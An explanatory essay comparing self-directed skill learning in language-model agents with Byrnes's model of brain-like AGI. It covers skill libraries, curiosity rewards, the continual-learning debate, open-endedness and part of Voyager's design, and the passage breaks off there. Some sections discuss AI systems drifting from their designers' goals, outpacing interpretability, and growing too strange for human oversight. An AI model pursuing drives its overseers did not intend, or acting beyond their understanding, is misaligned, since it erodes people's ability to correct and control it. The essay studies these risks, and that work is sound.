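# Self-directed skill learning in language-model agents, and how it compares with the curiosity-driven development expected of brain-like AGI

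## Self-directed learning in language-model agents and in brain-like AGI

In self-directed skill learning, the learner decides what to practise, keeps what worked and reuses it. People do this from infancy. Some software agents built around language models now pick their own exercises, save useful procedures or rewrite the program that runs them. Researchers also expect self-directed learning from brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and reason by the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has written about why such a machine would be hard to predict. Whether his reasons apply to today's agents depends on how each kind of system learns.

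### Language-model agents and where they store what they learn

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then normally freeze the weights and release the model. On its own, the model only produces text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called the scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request, for instance to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

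Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program whose tests fail. The agent runs the tests, edits a file, runs them again, and after several failures finds that the tests pass only while a certain database is running. The agent can store this small lesson in three places.

What the agent learned from its failed attempts is already in the context window, the text that the model can read at one time, because the attempts are still there. Storing it this way takes no extra effort, but it lasts only until the session ends. On a long job, the window fills up and the scaffold has to drop or shorten older material.

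The agent can also write the lesson to a file, either as a sentence of advice or as a short script that starts the database. A saved procedure that the agent can reuse is called a skill, and a skill library is a collection of skills that the agent can search and add to. Skills outlast the session, other copies of the agent can use them, and people can read, correct or delete them. But saving a skill doesn't change the model, so the skill helps only if the scaffold finds it at the right moment and puts it into the context window. The scaffold is also code, so an agent with permission to edit it can store improvements there, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does by rewriting its own program.

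Finally, somebody can train the model further on records of the session, which puts the lesson into the weights. An agent with the right tools could even start the training run itself. The agent then doesn't have to retrieve the lesson, and the lesson may affect tasks that nobody connected with databases. But training takes far more computation than writing a file, it can damage other abilities, and it spreads the lesson over many weights, where no one can read it as text.

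Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". Human experts collect the data, design the training signals and rebuild the model when its surroundings change, so the learning happens outside the machine. The claim is a fair description of the weights of an ordinary commercial model, but it is too strong for an agent with a skill library, whose behaviour can change from one week to the next while its weights stay the same.

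### Improving at given tasks and choosing what to learn

An agent can improve without directing its own learning. For example, an agent that answers a company's support requests and saves a script whenever it solves a new problem will probably get faster. But the customers determine what it practises, so it will never learn about refunds if no one asks about them.

Children, by contrast, switch between ways of learning unprompted. Dupoux and colleagues describe a toddler with a new toy, who may try it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and daydream about what the toy could do. In machine learning, engineers keep these ways of learning apart as separate methods and combine them by recipe. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with a System A that learns by observation, a System B that learns by acting, and a System M that uses internal signals to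 decide when to use each. The proposal is a roadmap, so it is evidence of what they think is missing but little evidence of how well the architecture would work.

Some language-model agents, such as the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager, have a cruder substitute for System M. Their scaffold contains an automatic curriculum, which picks the agent's next learning task based on its current state and record. These agents choose their next task only in a limited sense, since people wrote the instruction to choose and usually indicated what sort of task to prefer.

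Who sets an agent's goal can depend on the level at which one asks. It also matters whether success is judged by a game's rules, a test suite, a human or the model itself, and whether gains keep accumulating or level off after the agent learns some useful tricks. An agent can be self-directed in one respect but not another. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes its own code, but its designers chose the coding tests used to decide which changes count as improvements.

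### Byrnes's model of brain-like AGI

Byrnes argues in his series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, last revised in 2026) that a learner's reasons for learning come ultimately from built-in drives. He claims that the human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. In reinforcement learning, a learner adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. In the model-based kind, it also builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of its actions.

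Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which does not. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The series' second post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), says a system learns from scratch if its output is useless to the organism at first and becomes useful only through learning within one lifetime. Both a neural network with random initial weights and a blank flash drive meet this definition. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, calls Byrnes's division a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature.

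This view differs from the blank-slate idea of the mind because evolution supplies the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning in each region. It also supplies the Steering Subsystem, which sends reward signals that, for example, mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes gives the made-up example of a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one. The learning part of the brain works out how by trial and error, and the bird ends up with a song that everybody would call instinctive.

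Byrnes calls the split a hypothesis, and he expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, to reject it. As evidence from newborns, he cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. He also warns that experiments on newborns can easily mislead, and that scientists have argued for decades over whether babies really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. The largest source of his confidence is his own experience that the hypothesis keeps yielding satisfying explanations. That is a reason to take it seriously, but one researcher's success at fitting known facts is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction that could have failed. The question matters less for AGI than it might seem, because engineers can build a machine that learns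 from scratch whether or not the cortex does, and most deep learning already begins from random weights.

In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the equivalent of the Steering Subsystem, most importantly its reward function, and one long training run would take the place of a childhood. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes illustrates the need for a reward function with MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games. If its reward were always zero, he writes, it would output random moves forever.

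He expects programmers to include curiosity among an AGI's drives. He sorts possible drives into those a system needs to become generally intelligent, the remaining human ones such as social instincts, and new ones that programmers might invent, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. He puts curiosity in the first group, and the 2026 revision keeps it there. He argues that a knowledgeable AGI trying to design a better solar cell will look for new information because experience has taught it that information helps. A system that knows nothing has had no such experience, so early in training something built in must make exploration rewarding. He thinks the programmers could probably switch the drive off later.

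He doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. A purely curious system might keep finding deeper patterns forever in the shapes of clouds, or in an abstract computation it runs internally, and never take an interest in people or technology. Human newborns seem to have a mechanism that draws their attention to faces and speech, and he suspects that an AGI would need something similar.

### Two ways to reward curiosity

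Byrnes does not specify the exact form of the drive. In machine learning, curiosity (also called intrinsic motivation) is a reward that the learner generates internally. Dupoux and colleagues trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Deepak Pathak and colleagues in 2017. The two definitions of curiosity relevant here can lead to very different behaviour.

One definition rewards prediction error. The learner predicts what it will observe, and the reward is the size of its mistake:

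$$r^{\text{error}}_n = \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2$$

Here $x_n$ is what the learner observes on its $n$-th try at an activity and $\hat{x}_n$ is what it predicted. The learner gets more reward from surprising things than from familiar ones.

The other definition rewards learning progress, the amount by which the error falls:

$$r^{\text{progress}}_n = E_n - E_{n+1}$$

Here $E_n$ is the learner's expected squared error on that activity just before try $n$, and $E_{n+1}$ is its expected squared error after learning from that try.

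In a toy example, a learner is in a room with a lever and a coin. Pulling the lever always moves a pointer to 1. The learner first guesses 0 and closes 40% of the remaining gap on each try, so its error falls from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36. The coin shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner has already settled on the best possible guess, 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 on every toss, a squared error of 0.25.

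| Try | Lever: prediction error | Coin: prediction error | Lever: learning progress | Coin: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.640 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.250 | 0.011 | 0 |

A learner that always picks the larger prediction-error reward pulls the lever twice. On the third choice, the coin's reward is 0.25 and the lever's is 0.13, so the learner tosses the coin from then on. It has not quite mastered the lever, and it will never learn anything about the coin. The lever's total reward can never exceed about 1.56, while a hundred coin tosses yield 25. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen full of static.

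A learner that picks the larger learning-progress reward never touches the coin and stays with the lever, whose total reward cannot exceed its initial error of 1. As the lever becomes predictable, its reward shrinks towards zero, and the learner moves on once a larger reward is available elsewhere. If the room also held a harder puzzle on which each try reduced the error by a steady 0.02, the learner would switch to it after the fourth try on the lever, following an order of study that nobody had specified.

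A real learner cannot look up $E_n$ and has to estimate it. Suppose its guess for the coin has drifted to 0.6. Its squared error is then 0.16 when the coin shows 1 and 0.36 when it shows 0. A toss of 0 followed by a toss of 1 looks like progress of 0.20, which is more than the true progress on the third try of the lever. Averaging over many tosses removes this false progress, but the learner has to make all those tosses to find out that the coin offers no real progress.

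Rewarding learning progress also doesn't resolve Byrnes's worry about clouds. Noise stops producing reward, but an endless supply of learnable patterns keeps producing it, whether or not the patterns are useful to people.

A language-model agent with frozen weights normally has neither signal while it runs. If it is prompted to seek out new things, it follows that instruction as it would any other, and experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting behavior resembles curiosity.

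### Why Byrnes expects such a system to surprise its makers

Byrnes's case begins with learning from scratch, in which programmers would write the learning algorithm and the reward function, and the machine would learn everything else. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* he points out that this limits the programmers' control. They may want the machine to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they can't write code that refers to "Alzheimer's disease", because the concept is somewhere inside a huge structure that the machine built, and early in training it may not exist yet. Evolution, he argues, could not wire in a desire for many descendants for the same reason, since the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent descendants.

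The concepts are also hard to interpret. They have no labels, because no person put them in, and some may have no good description in words, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. Byrnes supports it but doubts that it will be enough, because even if careful study could explain a single concept, there would be millions of them, and they would keep changing as the machine ran. A developer who kept pausing the machine to inspect it would fall behind a less careful competitor.

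Language models share part of this problem, since they too start from random weights and hold concepts that people struggle to read. But when an agent learns after release by saving a skill as a file, the new material is text or code, which people can read without decoding it first. Reading ten thousand such files is still tedious, and a harmless-looking script can still do harm. Learning that goes into the agent's weights lacks this advantage.

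The remaining reason is what the machine does with its discoveries. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes argues that a system that can generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without end will produce a "self-generated distribution shift". A distribution shift is a change that takes a learner outside the range of situations it trained on. Such shifts usually come from changes in the world, but here the learner causes the shift by inventing options that did not exist while its makers were testing it.

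He illustrates this with a fable in which a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of the time, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream and hormonal birth control. She had also given people a drive for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, and she finds them indoors, exploring the worlds of video games. The drive is the same, but it is now satisfied by things Ev could hardly have listed in advance.

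Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace draw a milder lesson from human history. In Byrnes's summary, they argue that people still have children and have not died out, so a designer in Ev's position might be fairly pleased. Byrnes replies that Ev is fictional and readers can give her whatever goals they like, but that she is surprised in any case. This reply supports the claim that such a system would be hard to predict, but leaves open whether the surprises would be bad.

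Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope raise a different objection, that people generally know what they want long before they know how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he objects to super-plagues but has no idea how to make one. An AI that had absorbed human preferences might therefore apply them in situations no one had foreseen. Byrnes accepts that a robust motivation would do this, but doubts that it would stay robust while the AI repeatedly revised the concepts in which that motivation was expressed.

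Curiosity makes matters worse in his view. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), another post in the series, he lists it among rewards for something other than what the designers ultimately want. Switching it off later would not remove the behaviour. A grown system would keep exploring for the sake of its solar cell, because gaining knowledge helps with almost any long-term goal.

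Byrnes acknowledges that much then depends on supervision. Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, but human developers can watch their machines far more closely. Tests before release do little to reassure him because, he says, he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still cannot say what humanity will be like in the future. He considers oversight while the system runs more important. If people took part in each round of discovery, they could revise their instructions as new options appeared. He thinks many optimists have this arrangement in mind because people use language models this way today, but he is not convinced that it would last.

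## The theoretical dispute over whether a fixed language model can keep developing

Byrnes thinks an agent with frozen weights will run out of things it can learn, because notes can't give a model concepts that its weights don't already hold. Several readers who argued with him online think a model that writes good enough notes could keep learning. The two sides predict different results for a feasible experiment, and one group has built a model suited to a version of it.

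### Generation, selection and accumulation

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes divides progress into generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. Evolution generates variants of an organism, selects those that leave more offspring, and builds new variation on the survivors. Scientists generate ideas, drop the ones that fail and build on the rest. A system without accumulation can be good at its job and never improve. If a scaffold asks a model for ten answers, picks the best and deletes the others, the user gets a better answer, but the system is no better at the next task.

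Byrnes was partly answering Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning dies with them, and only slight changes in inherited traits reach the next generation. In Byrnes's summary, Pope adds that humans pass on far more ideas than other animals do, and that language models already resemble humans in this respect, so he expects no comparable jump from future AI. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is part of generation, and that Pope leaves out the other two ingredients. He says an AI that only generates can still help people who sort its output, but that nonsense piles up without those people, citing the misleading AI-made images that have flooded search results.

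He claimed in January 2025 that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. He didn't deny that chatbots can judge whether an idea is plausible, but he thought these judgements had no lasting effect. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense drops it for good, and a healthy scientific field removes its mistakes from the next textbook. A language model could make such corrections only within one context window, or when its developers retrained it.

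An agent with a skill library can make a correction last by deleting a faulty script. But whatever led the model to write the script is still in the weights, so the agent may well write it again.

### Judging ideas with and without outside evidence

Byrnes distinguishes between selecting ideas by testing them against new outside evidence and selecting them by discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with itself and with what the thinker already knows. Evolution uses only outside evidence, but mathematicians can get a long way on discernment. Byrnes says that a group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. People built modern mathematics this way before they had proof assistants, which are programs such as Lean that check every step of a formal proof.

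Computers now do well where a program can judge results perfectly. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, using built-in rules that determined who had won. Lean can similarly check proofs in formal mathematics. No such checker exists for military strategy, law or running a business, so Byrnes expects discernment to matter more there.

He raises the objection that fields without a checker hardly make progress, which suggests that human discernment isn't worth much. He concedes that this is partly true, but replies that somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means, and that some scientists make far more lasting progress from each measurement than others. Outside evidence, he writes, is the fuel, and discernment is "the engine and steering wheel". His main example of discernment is the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow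 and clumsy beside his colleagues and still rebuilt the foundations of large parts of mathematics. This is good evidence that quickness and judgement are different talents, but weaker evidence that judgement can succeed without checks, since Grothendieck worked among people who could find his errors.

Pope argues that a learner can improve without a teacher only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones, a condition Byrnes quotes and partly accepts. The learner can then generate many outputs, keep the best and train on them. Pope expects this loop to run longest in board games and formal proofs, where the checker is close to infallible. Elsewhere, the checker's scores eventually drift away from real quality.

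This can happen even with a fairly good judge. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 60% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones, and 90% of the persuasive wrong ones. Developers then train the next model on the accepted answers, and it reproduces the mix of those answers exactly.

| Rounds of retraining | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
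|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| 5 | 62% | under 1% | 37% |
| 10 | 48% | under 1% | 52% |

The model improves for three rounds because the judge removes the obvious mistakes. After that, almost all the remaining mistakes are ones the judge scores highly, and further training makes the model worse. An evaluation that stopped after the second round would have shown only the improvement.

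Byrnes thinks Pope's condition misses the most important feature of human discernment, that it improves with use. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are sound, even without outside feedback. In the example, progress would resume if the judge learned to spot persuasive errors after the third round. It is unclear whether language models can do this. Researchers who tested several open-source and commercial models found that the models were not reliably better at picking the best of their own earlier answers than at answering in the first place. The result is evidence against easy self-improvement in those models, but it doesn't show what a model trained specifically to judge could do.

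### What Byrnes counts as real continual learning

Continual learning usually means the ability to keep learning after release. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that people in the field use the term too narrowly, and he described what he calls "real" continual learning. His central examples are AlphaZero, the human brain over a lifetime, and the 2013 deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. All three permanently change their own parameters, and he lists three features they share.

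1. They acquire knowledge as well as information. A diary records what happened, but a person who has learned probability sees a card game differently.
2. They have a huge capacity for open-ended learning. They can start from random settings and reach expert level, and new learning can build on old learning in an ever-growing tower.
3. They can work out things that are not on display in their surroundings. The Atari program got better without an expert to copy, and humanity invented language and mathematics although no one else was there to teach them.

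Byrnes says that people who work on language models tend to see the problem as losing track of information, so they propose longer context windows or better systems for looking up notes. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

Byrnes illustrates this by taking literally the future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written about. He imagines sealing the data centre for the equivalent of 100 years and giving its inhabitants a virtual world to live in. If they are real geniuses, he says, they will have produced new sciences and new schools of philosophy by the time it is opened. He expects nothing of the kind from language models with frozen weights, however long their context windows are. He adds that over a single minute the two groups might look the same,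 because people can't form many new concepts in a minute either.

One reader objected that humans need data too, and that babies sealed in a room for a century would not even learn to talk. The babies are a poor comparison because Byrnes's geniuses are already educated. But the need for data does limit what the geniuses could discover. They could get far in mathematics and philosophy, but much less far in chemistry unless their virtual world simulated real chemistry accurately.

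According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, while Amodei was more optimistic.

Researchers long thought that the main obstacle to continual learning was catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on older ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this is much less serious in larger networks, which have room to store new material with less disturbance to the old. It adds that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would fail if each stage wiped out the one before. The essay finds today's models weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing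 learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another one quickly, and may then understand the earlier ones better. This is close to Byrnes's growing tower, although the essay leaves more room than Byrnes does for the possibility that notes could produce it.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes supports his view with a thought experiment. Suppose developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from a body of text, then train a language model from scratch on the rest. They freeze the weights, put several linear algebra textbooks into the context window, and ask hard questions whose answers are not in the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail, even if it can write unlimited notes.

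He bases this on how a language model produces text. The model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of processing layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, and the top layer determines the next token. After each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, the model adds the new token to the text and makes another pass with the same weights. Within a pass, results never move from a higher layer to a lower one, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can depend on one another.

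Almost every sentence of a linear algebra textbook relies on concepts from earlier chapters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 60 layers and needs ten of them to make sense of one unfamiliar concept. A question that depends on eight such concepts, each building on the last, would need 80 layers, more than the model has. Doing many calculations in parallel doesn't help, because the model can't start on one concept before it has made sense of the previous one.

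Byrnes says a model can't solve this problem by working out the first few concepts, writing them down and continuing from there, because its notes are only more text in the window. On the next pass, the frozen weights process the textbooks and the notes as if for the first time. A student reading the same books would change as she read, and after some weeks she would understand a sentence that had been gibberish to her. Her notes would work because she had learned, and her younger self, given the same notes, would still need weeks of study.

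Byrnes makes the same point about storing facts in a database. He imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC, who must invent a cheaper lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) using a database that holds the contents of a thousand textbooks. One entry gives the safe energy limit for a laser pulse, but Grog doesn't know what a laser is. A reader replied that textbooks contain organised explanations as well as facts. That is a fair criticism of the Grog example, but the linear algebra version already lets the model use whole textbooks.

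Byrnes doubts that a model can learn how to learn by imitating another learner. He considers a model trained to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as the Q-network goes from random to skilled play in the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. After the model's weights are frozen, he expects it to imitate the play in its training data, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays in ways the Q-network never did. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search every possible program and find the Q-network's learning algorithm among them. A real language model is limited to computations that fit in its forward pass. It would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the Q-network achieved by changing its weights millions of times.

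### Replies to Byrnes

In the most detailed reply, a reader accepts that a single forward pass is limited but denies that this limits a long series of passes. When the model writes a token, it puts a result from its top layer into text, which the bottom layers can read on the next pass. If the model writes itself a good explanation of matrices, its early layers might therefore take in the idea quickly. The model also stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and the reader argues that these could serve much the same purpose as updated weights.

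Whether this is right depends on how many layers the model needs to understand a note. In the 60-layer example, if a well-written note lets the model understand a concept in 15 layers, however many other concepts it builds on, the model can master six concepts, write up the sixth, and begin the next pass with 45 layers free for new ones. It can repeat this indefinitely. But if a note on the sixth concept makes sense only to a reader who has already worked through the first five, the model needs all 60 layers to understand it, and writing more notes won't let it learn more concepts. Byrnes expects the second case, since textbooks already contain the best explanations people could devise.

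The reader replied that reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing notes that it can later use, such as analogies with things it already knows, or several versions of one explanation. It could also teach the model to notice when it hasn't understood a passage and look for a better one. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this, that such training would be inefficient, and that AI developers may eventually need algorithms designed specifically for continual learning.

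This reply shows that Byrnes's argument doesn't prove impossibility. He claims that no text could explain an advanced concept of linear algebra to such a model within one pass, but nothing he says about layers supports a claim that general. The reply doesn't show, however, that a model could find the right text by itself. Human readers have limits too, and textbook authors often need several editions to find an explanation that works.

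Other readers suggested changing the architecture. One asked about letting the first layer read the last layer's results from the previous token, so the model wouldn't have to compress its understanding into words. Another described a network with a huge internal state that carries over from token to token. Byrnes grants that a state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate the billion weights of some other learner, but he doubts that anyone could train such a network or afford to run it.

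A different reply, from a reader, accepts most of what Byrnes says about concepts but questions whether it matters. The reader argues that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. Statistics, machine learning and writing fast programs already have well-developed concepts, and plenty of useful work remains that only combines them. The essay on the real problems of continual learning similarly argues that models need not learn as efficiently as mathematicians to reach new insights. If so, a fixed model could speed up research a great deal without ever meeting Byrnes's criteria.

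Byrnes himself relies on recombination when a reader points out that models now finish programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He answers that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks without learning anything new. That may be true, but he can explain any success on familiar subjects as recombination, so his position is hard to test with such successes.

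His everyday evidence has a similar weakness. He notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models do worse on unusual private code than on common tasks. Both facts fit his theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models do badly when they lack information, which a longer context window would help fix. He added in March 2026 that mathematicians had not seen models produce useful new conceptual frames, but observations of this sort go out of date quickly.

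Another reader suggested treating successive models from one company as a single learner, since each new release reflects the complaints and corrections that earlier ones received. On that view, language models have been learning continually for years. But company staff choose the data and run the training, so the learner is an organisation that includes people, and its progress is little evidence of what a frozen model can do alone. Systems that train their own weights are a separate case. Byrnes agrees that they would count as continual learners, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could give itself useful new concepts this way.

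### Experiments that could settle the matter

In March 2026 Byrnes said that nobody had run his linear algebra experiment. Removing linear algebra from modern training data is difficult because it also turns up in physics, economics and computer code. Training only on old text is easier. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have done this with talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

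*Introducing talkie* then describes a test of whether models of this kind could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared sixty years after their training text ended. The test compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on old text and the other on the web. Each model saw some randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem, and its score was the share of problems it solved at least once. In one success, a model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that moves the letters back.

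This is real learning from the context window, since no one could have written Python in 1930, but it is shallow. The model's answer is almost a copy of the example, with a plus sign changed to a minus, and simple ciphers are much older than 1930. The model also had 100 attempts, and an outside test picked out the one that worked. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few steps of learning, so he could accept this result without changing his mind.

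A more demanding test would use a subject with many layers of concepts. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, would be a better choice for talkie than linear algebra, which is unsuitable because mathematicians had developed it long before 1931. Researchers could write questions that depend on two, four, eight or more new concepts in sequence, and give them to three versions of the same model: one with a textbook in its context window, one with the textbook and time to write long notes, and one trained further on the textbook. If Byrnes is right, notes should add little on the deepest questions, while further training should help. On the opposing view, scores should keep rising as the model writes more notes.

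If all three versions failed, the result would not be evidence for either side of the dispute, since the model might be too weak. That is a serious risk at 13 billion weights, and the supply of old text limits how far anyone can scale up such a model. Researchers would also need to check that no later text had slipped into the training data. Most importantly, the questions would have to be new, with answers that no textbook contains, because a model can copy a worked example without understanding it.

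Byrnes suggests another experiment to test whether a model can learn to learn by imitation. Researchers would train the imitator on records that stop well before its teacher reaches its best play, then see whether the imitator keeps improving past anything in the records. A reader cited a published result as evidence that this already works, but agreed after discussion that its graph didn't show this, because the imitator had probably seen later stages of its teacher's progress.

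Another reader tested this on a small scale by training a small recurrent network to copy a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The training covered 50 choices, and the network kept learning correctly up to the hundredth. So a network can extend a learning rule beyond the length of its training, at least in a simple case. But this rule only has to track how often each machine has paid out, and it never builds on what it has learned to reach a harder idea.

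### Open-endedness from an observer's point of view

Byrnes's marks describe changes inside the learner, whereas *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) starts from what a system produces. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program, and an observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

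Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that if the observer stops studying at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than the one now under consideration. The system is learnable if

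$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, studying more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

An endless textbook meets both conditions if a reader's expected error on chapter $T$ after reading $t$ chapters is $T-t$. After one chapter, the expected error is 9 on chapter 10 and 19 on chapter 20, so later chapters are harder. After five chapters, the error on chapter 10 has dropped to 5, so reading helps. The static in the noisy-TV problem does not meet both conditions, because once the viewer knows the odds, no later picture is harder to predict than the current one. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of static also fails, because although each switch may surprise the viewer, watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next.

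Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding new ways to win that they could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. The answer also depends on the time span. An agent called AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so it was open-ended only over that period.

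Hughes and colleagues say that language models trained on a fixed body of data are not open-ended for an observer who can model that data, though they may seem so because the data covers more than anyone can remember. Hughes and colleagues allow that a model whose context window keeps changing could be open-ended, as long as some outside measure of validity separates good combinations of ideas from bad ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

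The two tests give different results when applied to the same systems. The table assumes a human observer. Hughes and colleagues themselves classify the Go program and the frozen model, and the other entries in their column follow from their definition.

| System | Open-ended by the definition of Hughes and colleagues? | Real continual learning by Byrnes's marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Go program training by self-play | Yes, for expert players | Yes |
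| Program learning one Atari game | Only until its play stops changing | Yes |
| Frozen language model on its own | No, though it may seem so | No |
| Frozen model adding to a store of tested programs | Yes, for as long as the programs stay novel and learnable | No |
| Student mastering an established science | No, for an observer who knows the science | Yes |

The frozen model with a store of programs is the important case for self-directed agents. If it keeps producing programs that surprise people and that people can learn from, Hughes and colleagues have no reason to care whether its weights change. Byrnes would say the model understands no more than it did on its first day, and would expect the surprises to run out. Researchers could measure the difference, for example by checking whether later programs use ideas the model could not have used at the start. The student is the reverse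 case, because she changes a great deal but produces nothing her teacher couldn't have predicted.

The tests can also give different results for a system whose discoveries become too strange for humans to follow. Hughes and colleagues require that humans be able to learn from what the system makes, so such a system is no longer open-ended for human observers. They warn that it may also be unsafe, because people can no longer guide it in an informed way. Byrnes's criteria don't require that anyone can follow the system, so by his standard it might be the most capable learner of all.

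## Voyager and other agents that set their own tasks in simulated worlds

Voyager is an agent from 2023 that plays the video game Minecraft, picks its own tasks and saves the programs that work. It runs on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with frozen weights. Researchers can count what such an agent achieves in a game and remove parts of its scaffold to find out which ones matter.

Minecraft puts the player in a large, randomly generated landscape of blocks and sets no final goal. Players dig up blocks and combine them into tools, and better tools give access to better materials. A wooden pickaxe can break stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Players call this order the tech tree.

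### One cycle, from task to saved skill

Voyager's scaffold gives GPT-4 a text description of the surroundings instead of an image of the screen, and GPT-4 controls the character by writing short JavaScript programs. These can call ready-made commands that mine a block, craft an item or fight an animal. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompts and several of the programs, so a reader can follow a skill from start to finish.

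The cycle begins with the automatic curriculum, a prompt to GPT-4 that lists what the character carries, which blocks and animals are nearby, and which tasks the agent has completed or failed. Once the agent has completed 15 tasks, the prompt also includes details such as hunger and the time of day, along with questions and answers about the game written by GPT-3.5, a cheaper model that can consult a Minecraft wiki. GPT-4 replies with one task in a fixed format, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel".

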